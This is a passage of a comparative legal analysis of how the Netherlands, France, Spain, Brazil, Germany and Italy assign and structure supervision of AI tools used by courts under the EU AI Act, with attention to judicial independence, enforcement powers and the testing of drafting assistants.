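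The Procurator-General could therefore establish that a drafting assistant leaves medical reports out of its summaries in benefit appeals, for instance by hiring a laboratory to run it on invented files. What the Procurator-General could do next is less clear. Article 79 of the AI Act requires authorities to demand corrective action when a system presents a risk, and the draft does not disapply it. But the provision that empowers Dutch authorities to take Article 79 measures is in chapter 3, which the draft does disapply. On the most natural reading, the Procurator-General could report the defect but not order the company to repair it. No supervisor could then withdraw a tool from judges in the middle of a case. This would resolve the conflict over withdrawal orders in the courts' favour, but the courts would have to decide for themselves to stop using the assistant.

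The draft adds one new instrument, a complaint procedure modelled on the existing one for judges' conduct. Any person or organisation with reason to think that a court, acting in its judicial capacity, has infringed the AI Act could ask the Procurator-General to bring the matter before the Supreme Court. The complaint could not concern the content of a judgment. The Procurator-General could reject it if, for example, it was plainly unfounded, unreasonably late or from someone without sufficient interest, and could also start a case without a complaint. The court's board would have to give the Supreme Court whatever information it considered necessary. The Supreme Court could hear witnesses and consult experts, and would then decide, with written reasons, whether the court had infringed the Act.

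An association of lawyers might collect enough cases to complain about a pattern of omissions that no single appellant could prove, provided the Procurator-General accepted that the association had an interest. The Supreme Court could order the board to hand over material that the association lacks. It could only ask others, including the software company, for information, though the Procurator-General's right of access to the provider's documents would partly make up for that.

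The procedure ends with a finding, and the draft provides no penalty and no power to order a remedy. A court board would probably find it very hard to ignore a reasoned decision of the Supreme Court, but compliance would depend entirely on the board's respect for that court. The Supreme Court would also rule on its own AI, because the draft expressly allows complaints about the Supreme Court and has its president decide them. A complaint about the Procurator-General's office would go first to the Procurator-General. The draft creates no such procedure for the Council of State, so a litigant there could complain only to the president of the division that decided the case.

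### The judges' council asks for more

After consulting the courts, the Dutch judicial council had no weighty objections to the draft, but it asked the government to clarify or change several provisions (Raad voor de rechtspraak, *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel uitvoeringswet AI-verordening*, opinion of 15 July 2026).

The Raad voor de rechtspraak's first concern was how the draft divides supervision between the Procurator-General and the AP. The Procurator-General would supervise only the high-risk systems in point 8(a), and the AP would apparently supervise all other uses of AI by courts. The Raad argued that these other systems can affect judicial independence too. It wanted the Procurator-General to also supervise banned practices, general-purpose AI systems, any other AI that may influence judicial work, and compliance with the duties on transparency and AI literacy.

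The draft's present split oddly gives an outside authority the most access to a court where its investigation is most likely to touch a judge's reasoning. The AI Act bans programs that predict whether someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of that person. If a criminal court used one, the AP could investigate the court with all the powers of chapter 3, including inspections and fines. If the same court used a faulty but lawful drafting assistant, the AP could not investigate, and the Procurator-General would have almost no powers.

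The Raad voor de rechtspraak also questioned whether enforcement could still deter anyone. Article 99 of the AI Act requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and the council found that the government had not explained how a supervisor without the usual instruments would meet that requirement, above all for banned practices. The question is fair, but it complicates the council's own first request. If the Procurator-General took over supervision of banned practices and Article 2.5 stayed as it is, courts would no longer face the fines that now apply to the most serious infringements. The two requests are compatible only if the Procurator-General receives some power to compel, such as the power to ask the Supreme Court for a binding order that a court stop using a system.

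Third, the Raad voor de rechtspraak asked for the Procurator-General to be exempted from taking part in the regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which developers can try out AI before release. Article 4.1 makes the market surveillance authorities jointly responsible for the sandbox, and Article 2.5 does not exempt the Procurator-General. The Raad feared that taking part could harm the judiciary's independence or create an appearance of bias.

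The text of the draft supports that fear more strongly than the opinion does. Under Article 4.1 the economics minister may make rules on who is admitted to the sandbox, on what conditions and at what price, and those rules would also cover an AI tool that a court wanted to test. The drafters guarded against a related danger when they allowed the minister to set policy rules on how the AP applies the chapters on the sandbox and on cooperation, but excluded the AP's work on systems covered by Article 74(8). The Procurator-General has no comparable protection. However, a complete exemption could keep a court's developers out of the sandbox, which may be one of the few places where they can get experienced outsiders to test their work. Voluntary participation, under rules that the minister does not write, would serve the courts better.

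Article 5.1, which the opinion does not mention, raises a similar problem. It requires all the national authorities, including ministers, to conclude a cooperation protocol with agreements on interpreting the AI Act's terms as uniformly as possible. Article 2.5 does not exempt the Procurator-General from this either. Ministers who litigate before the courts would therefore help decide, for instance, what counts as adequate human oversight of a judge's drafting tool. They could not impose an interpretation, but the Procurator-General would have to negotiate with them.

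The Raad voor de rechtspraak also found the phrase "judicial capacity" hard to apply. In Article 74 it limits what a supervisor may do to a court, and in the new complaint procedure it defines what people may complain about. For example, the council thought that software that assigns cases to judges might fall within judicial capacity, depending on how a court uses it, even though it is not high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines. A litigant might then have a right to complain about the software but find hardly any duty in the AI Act that the court could have broken.

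Its last doubt concerned courts that adapt a general-purpose model and build their own tool on it. If the court counts as the provider of both, the Commission's AI Office might become the sole supervisor. The Digital Omnibus has since removed that risk for high-risk court systems, but not for transcription or translation tools built this way.

### Where the Dutch bill stands

The Netherlands missed the August 2025 deadline for member states to name their authorities under the AI Act. In April 2026 the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat acknowledged that the government had accepted a delay to design the system carefully. The supervisors will receive their formal task and powers only when the Dutch implementing act enters into force. Until then, a Dutch court that used high-risk AI would have no designated supervisor under the AI Act.

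After the consultation, a revised bill has to go to the cabinet and then to the Council of State for advice. In a note, the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, the department in charge, expected the bill to reach the cabinet around the summer. The Council will advise on a bill that makes the president of its judicial division the supervisor of that division, although a different division gives the advice. The bill goes to parliament only once the government has found all the money for it.

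That condition may delay it. On 17 November 2026 El Boujdaini, Kathmann and a third member tabled a motion in the lower house, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig* (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026), noting that the government had not yet reserved any money for the AI supervisors from 2028. The motion asks the government to work out what they need before the spring budget of 2027. The high-risk duties start to apply on 2 December 2027, so 2028, the first full year of supervision, has no budget yet. The bill is still a draft, and its date of entry into force is blank.

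### France: one supervisor for each branch of the courts

In September 2025 the French government published a proposal for supervision under the AI Act. Three institutions, one from each of France's separate court systems, would supervise AI used by judicial authorities, whereas the Dutch draft has two supervisors. The Court of Cassation is the highest court for civil and criminal cases, and the Council of State is the highest for disputes with public authorities. The Court of Audit examines public spending and has a chamber that tries officials for serious financial misconduct. The proposal needed legislation to take effect.

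The scheme follows the division France had already made for personal data. Law no. 2024-449 of 21 May 2024, a broad statute on regulating the digital space, set up a data protection supervisor at each of the three institutions for the judicial work of its own branch. By extending this arrangement to AI, France avoids creating a new body.

AI products fit these divisions less neatly than court case files do. If a company sells the same drafting assistant to the administrative and civil courts, two supervisors will examine the same model, and they may disagree about whether it is accurate enough. Such disagreements matter less in data protection, because a supervisor there mostly looks at what a particular court did with particular records. If the institutions tested the product jointly and each supervised its own courts' use of it, they would avoid the duplication without any of them gaining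 authority over the others.

The Court of Audit's position is the most difficult, because it would supervise AI in financial cases that its own chamber hears. Suppose that chamber used a program to reconstruct payments and suggest which official had broken the rules. An accused official who doubted the program would have to complain to the institution trying the case. The Court of Audit probably has more experience of examining complex systems than either of the other two, since auditing is its main work, but that experience doesn't resolve the doubt about its impartiality. It would help if the institutions supervised each other's tools, for example if the Council of State supervised the Court of Audit's.

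### Spain: the council that also promotes judges

Spain intends to have its judicial council, the General Council of the Judiciary, supervise AI in the justice system. A preliminary draft law that the cabinet approved on 11 March 2025 gave the council this role, and a draft organic law of 2026 also names it. The Spanish constitution requires an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in the lower house, for the council's functions, so an ordinary AI law or a government decree would not be enough. The 2026 law is still a draft, so it does not yet give the council any powers under the AI Act.

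As in France, the choice extends an existing role, because the council already supervises data protection in the courts' judicial work. This choice has a clear advantage over the Dutch and French designs because the council does not decide cases, so no court would supervise its own drafting tool. The council is also separate from the justice ministry and the regional governments, which usually supply court software in Spain.

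Spain's parliament elects all twenty of the council's ordinary members, twelve of whom must be judges, by a three-fifths majority. The parties failed to agree on new members from 2018 to 2024, so the old council stayed in office for more than five years after its term ended. A supervisor chosen this way can be exposed to party politics even if ministers cannot instruct it.

The council also appoints judges to senior posts and disciplines them. If it obtained records of how individual judges used an AI tool, those records could affect their careers. A judge hoping for promotion might then accept the tool's suggestions too often. The same concern applies, less strongly, to the Dutch Procurator-General, who can seek a judge's dismissal. A rule keeping usage records from officials who handle appointments and discipline would reduce the danger, as would testing on invented files wherever that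 is enough.

The 2025 draft made the Central Electoral Board, which oversees Spanish elections, the supervisor of AI in democratic processes. Eight of the board's thirteen members are Supreme Court judges drawn by lot, and the other five are professors proposed by the parties in the lower house. The board would supervise systems used by others, such as a party's chatbot for persuading voters, but this role would not make it the tester of vote-counting software. The final legislation could still change the board's role.

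### Brazil: rules already in force

Brazil's National Council of Justice regulated the courts' use of AI without waiting for a general AI law. Its Resolution 615 of 11 March 2025, which replaced a 2020 resolution, binds the courts under the council's authority. Nine of the council's fifteen members are judges, and the president of the Supreme Federal Court chairs it. The council has no authority over that court, which uses its own generative assistant, MARIA.

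The resolution forbids some uses, such as predicting how likely a person is to reoffend from their character or behaviour. It classes the remaining systems as high-risk or low-risk. Systems that weigh evidence or conclude how the law applies to the facts of a case are high-risk, while those that transcribe or remove names are low-risk. A court that builds or buys a system makes the first classification itself. High-risk systems require regular audits, continuous monitoring and an assessment of their effects, while low-risk systems need only periodic review. A national committee on AI in the judiciary updates the categories, and the courts register their systems on a shared platform called Sinapses.

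Brazil and the EU classify drafting assistants differently. The Brazilian resolution treats software that drafts supporting text for a judge as low-risk, provided that the judge supervises it and decides the final version. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, meeting those conditions would not change the software's risk classification. The Brazilian rule is easier for courts to comply with, but it exempts from regular audit the kind of tool that judges are likely to use most, and relies instead on the judge's supervision, a check that Satterthwaite calls a myth.

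The duty to audit also does not prove that courts have done so. The resolution leaves much of the work to the court that runs the system, and a litigant can judge the result only if the court publishes what it tested, which files it used, and what it found.

### Skill and leniency

The usual objection to all these designs is that judges know little about testing software and will go easy on their colleagues. Most judges do know little about testing software. Dutch members of parliament raised the problem of expertise in written questions to the government, published in Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). One party asked how supervisors with little experience of AI, including those for the administration of justice, would acquire the knowledge they need. Another pointed out that AI specialists are scarce. The inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) had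 similarly warned in its *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024) that supervisors can take on new tasks only if they have the money and staff.

Judges can resolve disputes about AI without being engineers, just as they decide patent and medical negligence cases with the help of experts. The Dutch draft lets the Supreme Court consult experts on AI complaints. But a supervisor also has to notice problems before anyone complains, which requires staff who know what to ask vendors for and can tell when a test is too easy. A handful of engineers would probably be enough for the few products that a country's courts use, but their salaries would need funding.

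Under Article 5.4 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the economics minister and the AP may develop expertise and testing facilities and make them available to the other supervisors. A Procurator-General without a budget would be tempted to borrow the minister's engineers, and the executive would then be testing the courts' AI after all. Borrowing engineers from the AP, or hiring a university laboratory under a contract that the Procurator-General controls, would avoid this.

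Leniency is harder to measure, and the European designs have no record yet under the AI Act. Judges overturn each other's decisions every day, which is some evidence that they can find fault with colleagues. But an appeal court works in public, with two opposing parties pressing it to be right. A supervisor examining a tool that the whole judiciary has bought, and that the supervisor may also use, faces no such pressure, and a critical finding might cast doubt on thousands of past judgments. Even an honest supervisor would be considerably tempted to call a serious defect minor. Publishing the supervisor's findings would be the simplest safeguard. Article 13s of the Dutch draft requires the Supreme Court to send its decision on a complaint to the complainant and the court's board, but does not require it to tell anyone else.

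## Germany: an independent chamber inside a federal regulator

Germany has put the supervision of court AI outside the judiciary. A special chamber at the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the regulator for electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, checks the high-risk systems that must have an independent supervisor under Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act. The agency has technical staff and experience of checking products, which a supervisor inside the judiciary would have to acquire, but the agency is part of the executive.

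Unlike the Dutch draft, the German act is already law. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 11 June 2026. According to Pappelbaum (2026), in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, an attempt to send it to a mediation committee failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The official text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 22 July 2026. The act was published on 28 July and took effect the next day. Its main part is abbreviated KI-MIG.

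### Three members with two jobs

Section 2(5) of the KI-MIG makes the chamber responsible for high-risk systems used in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes. These include a federal court's drafting assistant and a party's chatbot for persuading voters.

Under section 4, the agency's president chairs the chamber and the vice-presidents are its other members. They decide by simple majority. By law, the chamber is completely independent and may not seek or accept instructions. It uses the agency's staff and equipment, but employees answer only to the chamber's members while they work for it. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, with the first report due by 31 March 2027.

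The government explained the model in its bill, which the Bundestag printed in March 2026. It had considered making the whole agency independent or creating an independent department within it, but chose to copy the agency's existing ruling chambers, small panels that decide regulatory cases. It argued that placing the chamber inside an existing agency does no harm as long as nobody can instruct or supervise the chamber. The Normenkontrollrat (2026), a council that reviews the costs and reasoning of federal bills, found on 9 February that the ministry had examined alternatives and justified its choice clearly, though this does not establish that the choice is lawful.

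The difficulty is that the three members also run an agency that is in the economics ministry's portfolio and depends on the government for money and posts. Suppose the chamber finds a serious fault in software that the federal migration office uses to assess asylum claims. The president may have to order the software withdrawn in the same week as budget talks about new posts for the agency. Even without an instruction from a minister, the president would see that the order might affect those talks.

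The government also chooses the members. An advisory council of Bundestag members and Bundesrat representatives proposes the president and vice-presidents. But the government makes the final decision, as Sombetzki (2026) told the Bundestag's digital committee in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Under the agency's founding statute, the president normally serves for five years, and the government can dismiss the president early only for an important reason, such as serious misconduct. The KI-MIG adds no protection for the members' work in the chamber.

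These rules probably satisfy Articles 41 to 44 of the EU police data protection directive, which set the standard for the chamber. The five-year term exceeds the minimum in the directive, which permits dismissal only for serious misconduct or loss of the qualifications for office. A president who hopes for a second term still has a reason to avoid annoying the government, but so does a government-appointed data protection commissioner.

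The chamber has more difficulty meeting the directive's rules on staff and budget and its ban on incompatible occupations. The KI-MIG gives the chamber no budget of its own, only the use of the agency's resources. The rule that employees answer only to the chamber's members keeps the ministry out of the chain of command. But those members are also the employees' ordinary superiors, and the employees return to ordinary agency work afterwards. The hardest question is whether running an agency under a ministry is an incompatible occupation. In the Austrian case of 2012, the Court of Justice found that freedom from instructions did not make up for such ties to the executive.

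In an earlier dispute over the agency's independence, the Court of Justice held in September 2021 (case C-718/18) that Germany had breached EU energy law, partly because government regulations set out how the agency was to calculate network charges. The judgment concerned energy directives and general rules rather than orders in single cases, but it suggests that the court would examine the chamber closely if a case reached it.

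Sombetzki also questioned whether the agency's three leaders are equally able to judge a court's AI, since they divide its fields among themselves and one vice-president is responsible only for energy. Under the KI-MIG the agency also has to promote AI innovation and run a regulatory sandbox, so its president will have to encourage developers while policing some of them.

### Does Article 74(8) allow it?

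The state governments doubted that the chamber was lawful. The Bundesrat's legal committee set out the objection in the *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) of 16 March, and the full Bundesrat adopted it on 27 March. The Bundesrat argued that Article 74(8) lets member states choose only the data protection authority or an authority designated under the police directive, and that a chamber made up of the agency's own leaders might not meet Articles 41 to 44. It asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities to avoid infringement proceedings by the European Commission.

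This objection has a stricter and a milder version. On the stricter one, the "other authority" in Article 74(8) must already supervise how the police handle personal data, as a separate body does in some countries. The chamber does not do this work, so it would not qualify however independent it was. On the milder version, any authority may qualify if it meets the same conditions, and the dispute is about budget, staff and second jobs. The milder version fits the wording better, because Article 74(8) refers to the conditions in those articles and does not mention a body's existing tasks. Even so, Germany is taking a greater legal risk than the Netherlands, France or Spain, which all build on existing data protection supervisors.

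Sombetzki compared the chamber with the federal data protection commissioner, whom the Bundestag elects directly. The commissioner has a separate section in the federal budget and is subject only to the law. The chamber is also subject only to the law, but it lacks the other two safeguards, and section 4 does not explain how the one it has will be secured.

In its bill, the government gave three reasons for passing over the data protection authorities. It said that companies and public bodies would face unclear boundaries between supervisors. The authorities might also interpret the AI Act differently, since they concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. And AI specialists are scarce, so several authorities would compete for them. In its answer to the Bundesrat, in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026),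 the government said only that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met Articles 41 to 44.

The shortage of specialists is a good reason, because one team that tests products for policing, migration and courts will learn faster than several small ones. The other two reasons are weaker, because the KI-MIG itself divides supervision among the agency, the financial regulator, existing product safety authorities, media regulators and the sixteen states. A focus on fundamental rights is also hardly a drawback in a supervisor of court tools, since the main danger of a bad tool is an unfair judgment.

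Parliament left section 4 unchanged. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the governing CDU/CSU and SPD supported the amended bill in committee, the AfD and the Greens opposed it, and the Left abstained. The committee added a duty to evaluate the supervisory structure within 18 months, or by late January 2028. The high-risk duties for court tools begin on 2 December 2027, so the first evaluation will cover less than two months of their operation.

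### What the chamber can do to a court

The chamber has the powers that the Dutch draft withholds from the Procurator-General. Under section 11 it can demand documents, inspect premises during business hours, examine systems remotely and order a company to correct or withdraw a product. It may bring in outsiders for technical work, so it could hire a university laboratory to test a drafting assistant. The chamber can fine a vendor that breaches its duties under the AI Act, but section 17(2) rules out fines against public bodies, including courts. This is close to the narrower clause missing from the Dutch draft, because the supervisor can punish the company but not the judges who bought the product.

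Two other provisions limit the chamber's influence over judges. Under the AI Act, the police need permission from a judge or an independent authority for certain uses of biometric identification. Section 4(5) bars the chamber from reviewing whether the legal conditions for that permission were met, though it can examine the face-recognition software itself. Section 14 covers real-world trials of high-risk systems, for which the provider needs the supervisor's approval. If the supervisor does not respond within 30 days, the approval counts as given, so it cannot block a trial in a court by leaving the application unanswered.

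Section 9(3) of the act gives ministries back some influence. A supervisor that finds a breach by a public body must inform the authority that oversees that body, and must let that authority comment before taking any measure, unless the case is urgent or the public interest requires otherwise. The act uses a definition of public bodies that includes courts, but it does not say which authority oversees a court for this purpose. For a federal court's administration, the obvious candidate is a federal ministry, usually the justice ministry. The ministry cannot veto the measure, but it would learn about a fault in the judges' software and could argue for a particular remedy. An exception for judicial work that let the court's president or judges' representatives comment instead would have fitted Article 74(8) better.

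A public body can ask the agency whether a program counts as AI and whether it is high-risk. Under section 12, the agency may answer only if it has an agreement with the responsible federal or state ministry, which must cover the costs and posts involved. A court unsure about its case-file tool therefore cannot get this advice until a ministry signs and pays. The agency publishes the main points of its answer, so other courts can at least use those.

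Section 2(7) goes much further for the federal tax authorities. If the Federal Network Agency believes that a tax authority's AI breaches the AI Act, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. The agency can set a deadline, and if the two have not agreed by then, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry. The ministry can therefore take over a case about its own subordinate authorities by letting the deadline pass without agreeing.

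The government defended this rule by citing Article 108 of the constitution, which protects the federal tax administration's control over its own affairs. It added that the agency may still investigate without the ministry's consent, and that the ministry must act impartially once it takes over. The Bundestag's committee extended the rule to a pension fund for public employees. No such clause applies to courts, and one would plainly breach Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act. Tax offices are not independent bodies, but taxpayers who challenge an AI-assisted assessment have the same interest in having the software checked impartially.

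### Most courts fall to the states

The chamber will supervise few German courts because the states run nearly all of them. The handful of federal courts are mostly at the top of each branch. Under section 2(6), authorities named by state law supervise a state's public bodies when they supply or use AI. The section uses the federal data protection act's definition of public bodies, which includes courts. The section also covers municipalities, which do much of the work in elections.

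The digital ministry (BMDS) published its first draft, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, dated 11 September 2025. The government's bill later added the exception for the states. The government argued that, under the constitution, a federal authority may not supervise the states' public bodies because the states have a statehood of their own. It kept to this position even when the Bundesrat proposed federal supervision for only the first twelve months.

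The states were divided about their new task. The Bundesrat's digital committee wanted to delete section 2(6), arguing that the states would struggle to find specialists and might interpret the AI Act in sixteen different ways. The full Bundesrat instead asked for a clause allowing states to transfer the work to the Federal Network Agency by treaty. The government promised to consider it, but the clause does not appear in the final act. The government estimated that all the states' work under the act would cost them about €33.1 million a year, including municipalities' costs, plus a one-off €28,000, a figure the states found unrealistic.

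The KI-MIG does not name the state authorities or set a deadline for choosing them, although the EU's own deadline has passed. The states are still bound by Article 74(8), and the government's explanation of the bill states that they must meet the same standard of independence where it applies. A state therefore could not give its courts' AI to an ordinary department of its justice ministry. Its data protection commissioner would be the legally safest choice. The GDPR excludes courts' judicial work from supervision by data protection authorities, but that exclusion does not apply under the AI Act.

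As in France, several supervisors may have to examine the same product, and in Germany there could be sixteen. The act is also unclear about who supervises the product's vendor. Read literally, section 2(6) gives the state supervisors every case in which a state body uses an AI system, which could include the vendor's own duties. But the constitutional reason for the exception covers only the state body, so the chamber should keep its power over a private vendor. Otherwise, a withdrawal order for the same fault in the same software might apply in Bavaria but not in Saxony.

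The Bundesrat suggested a remedy called "one tests for all", in which authorities would recognise each other's tests. The government declined to commission a study of it. In the Bundestag paper, the government argued that the constitution forbids mixing federal and state administration, so the federal agency can advise a state authority but cannot decide for it. It left open whether the states could arrange binding tests among themselves. The states could save most of the work without binding decisions, since most of the work is running the tests, and a state authority could use another's results and still reach its own conclusion.

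### The Hesse court network

German law dealt with executive control of court technology before the AI Act, in a dispute in Hesse. The state had a government data centre, the Hessische Zentrale für Datenverarbeitung, run the courts' computer network. The data centre was subordinate to the state's finance ministry, and its administrators had the technical means to open files stored on the network, including judges' drafts and notes.

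A group of Hessian judges objected, arguing that the executive should not administer their documents at all. The state is often a party before its own courts, and a judge who suspects that officials can read a draft may write it differently or keep it off the network. Under section 26 of the German Judiciary Act, a judge can ask a special service court to decide whether a supervisory measure impairs judicial independence.

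In April 2010 the appeal court for judges' service matters in Frankfurt ruled partly in their favour. It held that the data centre's role was unlawful until the justice ministry set binding rules on how the centre handled documents from the judges' decision-making, and could check compliance jointly and on an equal footing with the judges' elected representatives.

The judges appealed because they wanted the data centre to stop running the network. On 6 October 2011, in case RiZ(R) 7/10, the Federal Court of Justice dismissed the appeal, leaving the two conditions in place. The court did not regard an administrator's technical ability to open a file as a breach of independence in itself, since any network needs administrators. The judges then turned to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined on 17 January 2013 to take up their complaint (2 BvR 2576/11). The refusal left the earlier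 judgment standing but carries less weight as a precedent than a full decision.

Hesse had meanwhile passed a statute in December 2011 creating an information technology office for the judiciary and a control commission that includes judges. The commission oversees how administrators treat judges' documents, so that judges do not have to rely only on the ministry's assurances.

The Hesse rulings give the executive more room than a strict reading of *Commission v Germany* would. A government office may run the courts' equipment if it follows binding rules and judges can help to check that it does. But the rulings concerned storage and access, where a network administrator might read a judge's draft. An AI tool can also influence what the judge writes. A state that builds a drafting assistant in its own data centre therefore has a stronger duty to justify itself than Hesse did, and a promise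 not to open files would not be enough.

The two conditions still offer a practical model for testing. When a state authority needs records of how judges use a tool, binding rules could specify which records it sees, require the judges' names to be removed, and bar it from passing anything to a ministry. Elected judges could then check the access logs. They would also need someone to compare the assistant's summaries with the original files, because access logs don't show what a summary left out.

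## Italy: a justice ministry that authorises AI in courts

Judges in Hesse objected to a government office storing their drafts. Italy's justice ministry has more power over judges' technology, because it decides which AI tools the ordinary courts may use. It has had that power since 10 October 2025 under the country's general AI law, the Parlamento italiano's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025). The law gives no part in the decision to the Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura (CSM), the council that appoints, promotes and disciplines Italian judges and prosecutors.

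### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, only the judge may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what rulings to issue. A judge therefore may not let a program decide whether a witness is credible. The paragraph doesn't regulate what a program may show the judge before the decision.

Under paragraph 2, the justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and carrying out ancillary administrative tasks. "Simplifying judicial work" could cover almost anything, including a tool that condenses a long case file. Organisation is also hard to separate from judging. In *Prime riflessioni sull'IA*, Iannone (2025), an appeal judge in Naples, gave the example of software that distributes cases among judges, which has to classify each case in law before assigning it. Iannone also noted that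 paragraph 2 does not specify which kind of legal instrument the ministry must use.

Under paragraph 3, the ministry authorises both trials and regular use of AI in the ordinary (civil and criminal) courts until the EU AI Act is fully implemented. It must first consult two government agencies, AgID, which promotes digital technology in public administration, and ACN, which is responsible for national cybersecurity. It does not have to follow their advice. The paragraph does not cover the tax courts. Their own governing council, the Consiglio di Presidenza della Giustizia Tributaria, adopted AI guidelines on 3 March 2026 (*Delibera n. 275/2026*).

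Under paragraph 4, the minister promotes AI training for judges through the guidelines the minister sends to their training school. The CSM also sends the school guidelines, but the ministry that selects a tool still has a say in what judges learn about its faults.

### A temporary power without an end date

The Digital Omnibus delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, which prolonged the ministry's power by sixteen months without any change to the Italian law. The power could last longer, because it ends at the Act's full implementation, which the Italian law does not define. The start of the high-risk duties is the most natural end point, but the ministry could argue for 2 August 2030, the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities.

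The CSM has weakened its own position. Its *Aggiornamento delle raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia*, adopted on 22 July 2026, traces the ministry's power to authorise tools to paragraph 2, which has no end date and does not require the ministry to consult anyone. On that reading, the power is permanent. The law's wording suggests that the power comes from paragraph 3 instead, since only that paragraph mentions authorisation.

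Even if the power lapses, no independent tester will take the ministry's place. In its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), the CSM expected judges eventually to use only systems with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. It wrote that this certification would spare judges checks they cannot carry out themselves. But the company that sells a drafting assistant awards the mark to its own product, so under the EU AI Act the mark provides less assurance than the CSM expects.

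### Equipment or influence?

Article 110 of the Italian constitution makes the justice minister responsible for organising and running justice services, but leaves the CSM's powers intact. Article 101 makes judges subject only to the law, and Article 104 makes the judiciary independent of every other power.

*Il modello costituzionale di ordinamento giudiziario e la sfida della digitalizzazione* (Dal Canto and Rovelli, 2025) describes two ways lawyers have read Article 110. The narrow reading limits the minister to providing resources such as buildings, support staff and computers. The broader reading, which fewer scholars hold, also lets the minister ensure that judges do their work properly. The Constitutional Court took a position in between. In judgment 168 of 1963, it struck down a rule under which the CSM could act on judges' careers only at the minister's proposal. It has also held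 that the ministry and the CSM should cooperate, each within its own powers.

None of this settles who should choose an AI tool. The case against the ministry runs as follows:

1. A judge who uses an AI tool decides partly on the basis of what the tool selects, puts first and leaves out.
2. The tool's design and settings determine that selection, and neither the judge nor the parties' lawyers can see them.
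3. The ministry chooses the tool and some of its settings, and judges may not use a tool that it has not authorised.
4. The ministry can therefore influence judgments without giving anyone an instruction, and the judge may not notice.
5. Articles 101 and 104 protect judges from such influence, so choosing the tool is more than a "service" under Article 110.

De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, makes most of this argument. One example is a case-law search configured to discard judgments that depart from the dominant line of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil and criminal court. A judge who used it would conclude in good faith that no court had ever ruled differently.

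Mafia trials offer another example of how little paragraph 1 of the law may help. Italian courts do not convict someone of mafia membership on the uncorroborated word of one cooperating witness, but a second such witness can corroborate it. A judge might ask an assistant to list the defendants whom two cooperating witnesses accuse, and then write the judgment personally. The judge would formally have made every decision, but the list would have determined much of the outcome. If the second witness had only repeated what the first said, a simple count of accusers would not reveal it. De Robbio considers such use lawful as long as the judge adds legal reasoning that a reader can follow, but notes that the assistant can write that reasoning too.

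The third premise is the weakest, because when the ministry buys a general assistant from a large company, the company determines most of its behaviour. The fourth premise establishes only that influence is possible. In *Commission v Germany*, the Court of Justice held that the risk of influence was enough, but that case concerned data protection authorities, and no Italian court has applied the same test to judges' software.

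The ministry's best reply is that it supplies equipment and judges take the decisions. It has provided the courts' computers for decades, and nobody thinks that choosing a word processor amounts to deciding cases. Judges need not use an AI tool they distrust. Someone must also be responsible for network security, because a judge who pastes a confidential file into a free chatbot may send it to a company abroad. The CSM accepts much of this, and in July 2026 it described identifying and authorising tools as exclusively the ministry's task.

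The reply is convincing on security but less so on content, because an AI tool, unlike a word processor, can determine which evidence a judge reads first. A judge who finds the authorised tool inaccurate may do without it but may not switch to a better one.

The ministry also has its own interests. People whose civil or criminal cases took too long can claim compensation from it, and the appeal courts that hear these claims may use the ministry's assistant to read them. Italy had also promised to cut its case backlog by June 2026 in return for EU recovery funds. De Robbio fears that judges under such pressure will accept ready-made text. The same pressure might lead the ministry to choose a fast tool over a thorough one, even if it didn't want to influence any particular case.

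Article 110 clearly allows the ministry to check security and cost, but the CSM is better placed to assess whether a tool distorts judging. In a July 2024 report, which Dal Canto and Rovelli quote, the CSM asked to assess court software from the design stage to make sure that its structure did not constrain judges.

### What the judicial council asked for

The CSM gave its opinion on the AI bill on 24 September 2025 according to Dal Canto and Rovelli, or on 25 September according to the CSM itself. Parliament had already given the bill final approval on 17 September, so the opinion could not change it. The council warned that the ministry's rules might go beyond organising services and interfere in practice with judicial work. It complained that the law required neither its agreement nor its advice, and wanted the ministry to be required at least to consult it.

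The recommendations of 8 October 2025 were milder. According to Dal Canto and Rovelli, an earlier draft had claimed a role for the CSM alongside the ministry in testing and using AI, while the final text mentions only the council's "unavoidable presence" in governing it. They see this as resigned acceptance of a subordinate role. But judges already had an AI assistant on their computers, which also gave the council a practical reason to issue rules quickly rather than prolong a dispute over powers.

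Those rules excluded unauthorised AI from judicial work in the strict sense. Judges could use the ministry's tools for tasks such as searching legal scholarship, planning hearings and preparing standard drafts in simple cases, provided that a person reviewed the result. They were not allowed to enter sensitive or confidential data. The CSM also asked the ministry to consider commissioning an AI system for the courts, because it did not consider confidentiality clauses in a commercial supplier's contract satisfactory. It suggested running models on servers the ministry controlled or on judges' own machines, which would protect judges from the supplier but make them more dependent on the ministry.

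The council made three proposals for testing:

- a permanent group of experts from several disciplines, possibly including outsiders, to evaluate systems independently and develop common methods for checking how courts use AI
- a sandbox for controlled trials, in which the ministry and the CSM would take part as equals
- periodic audits of how AI affects judicial work and the organisation of the courts

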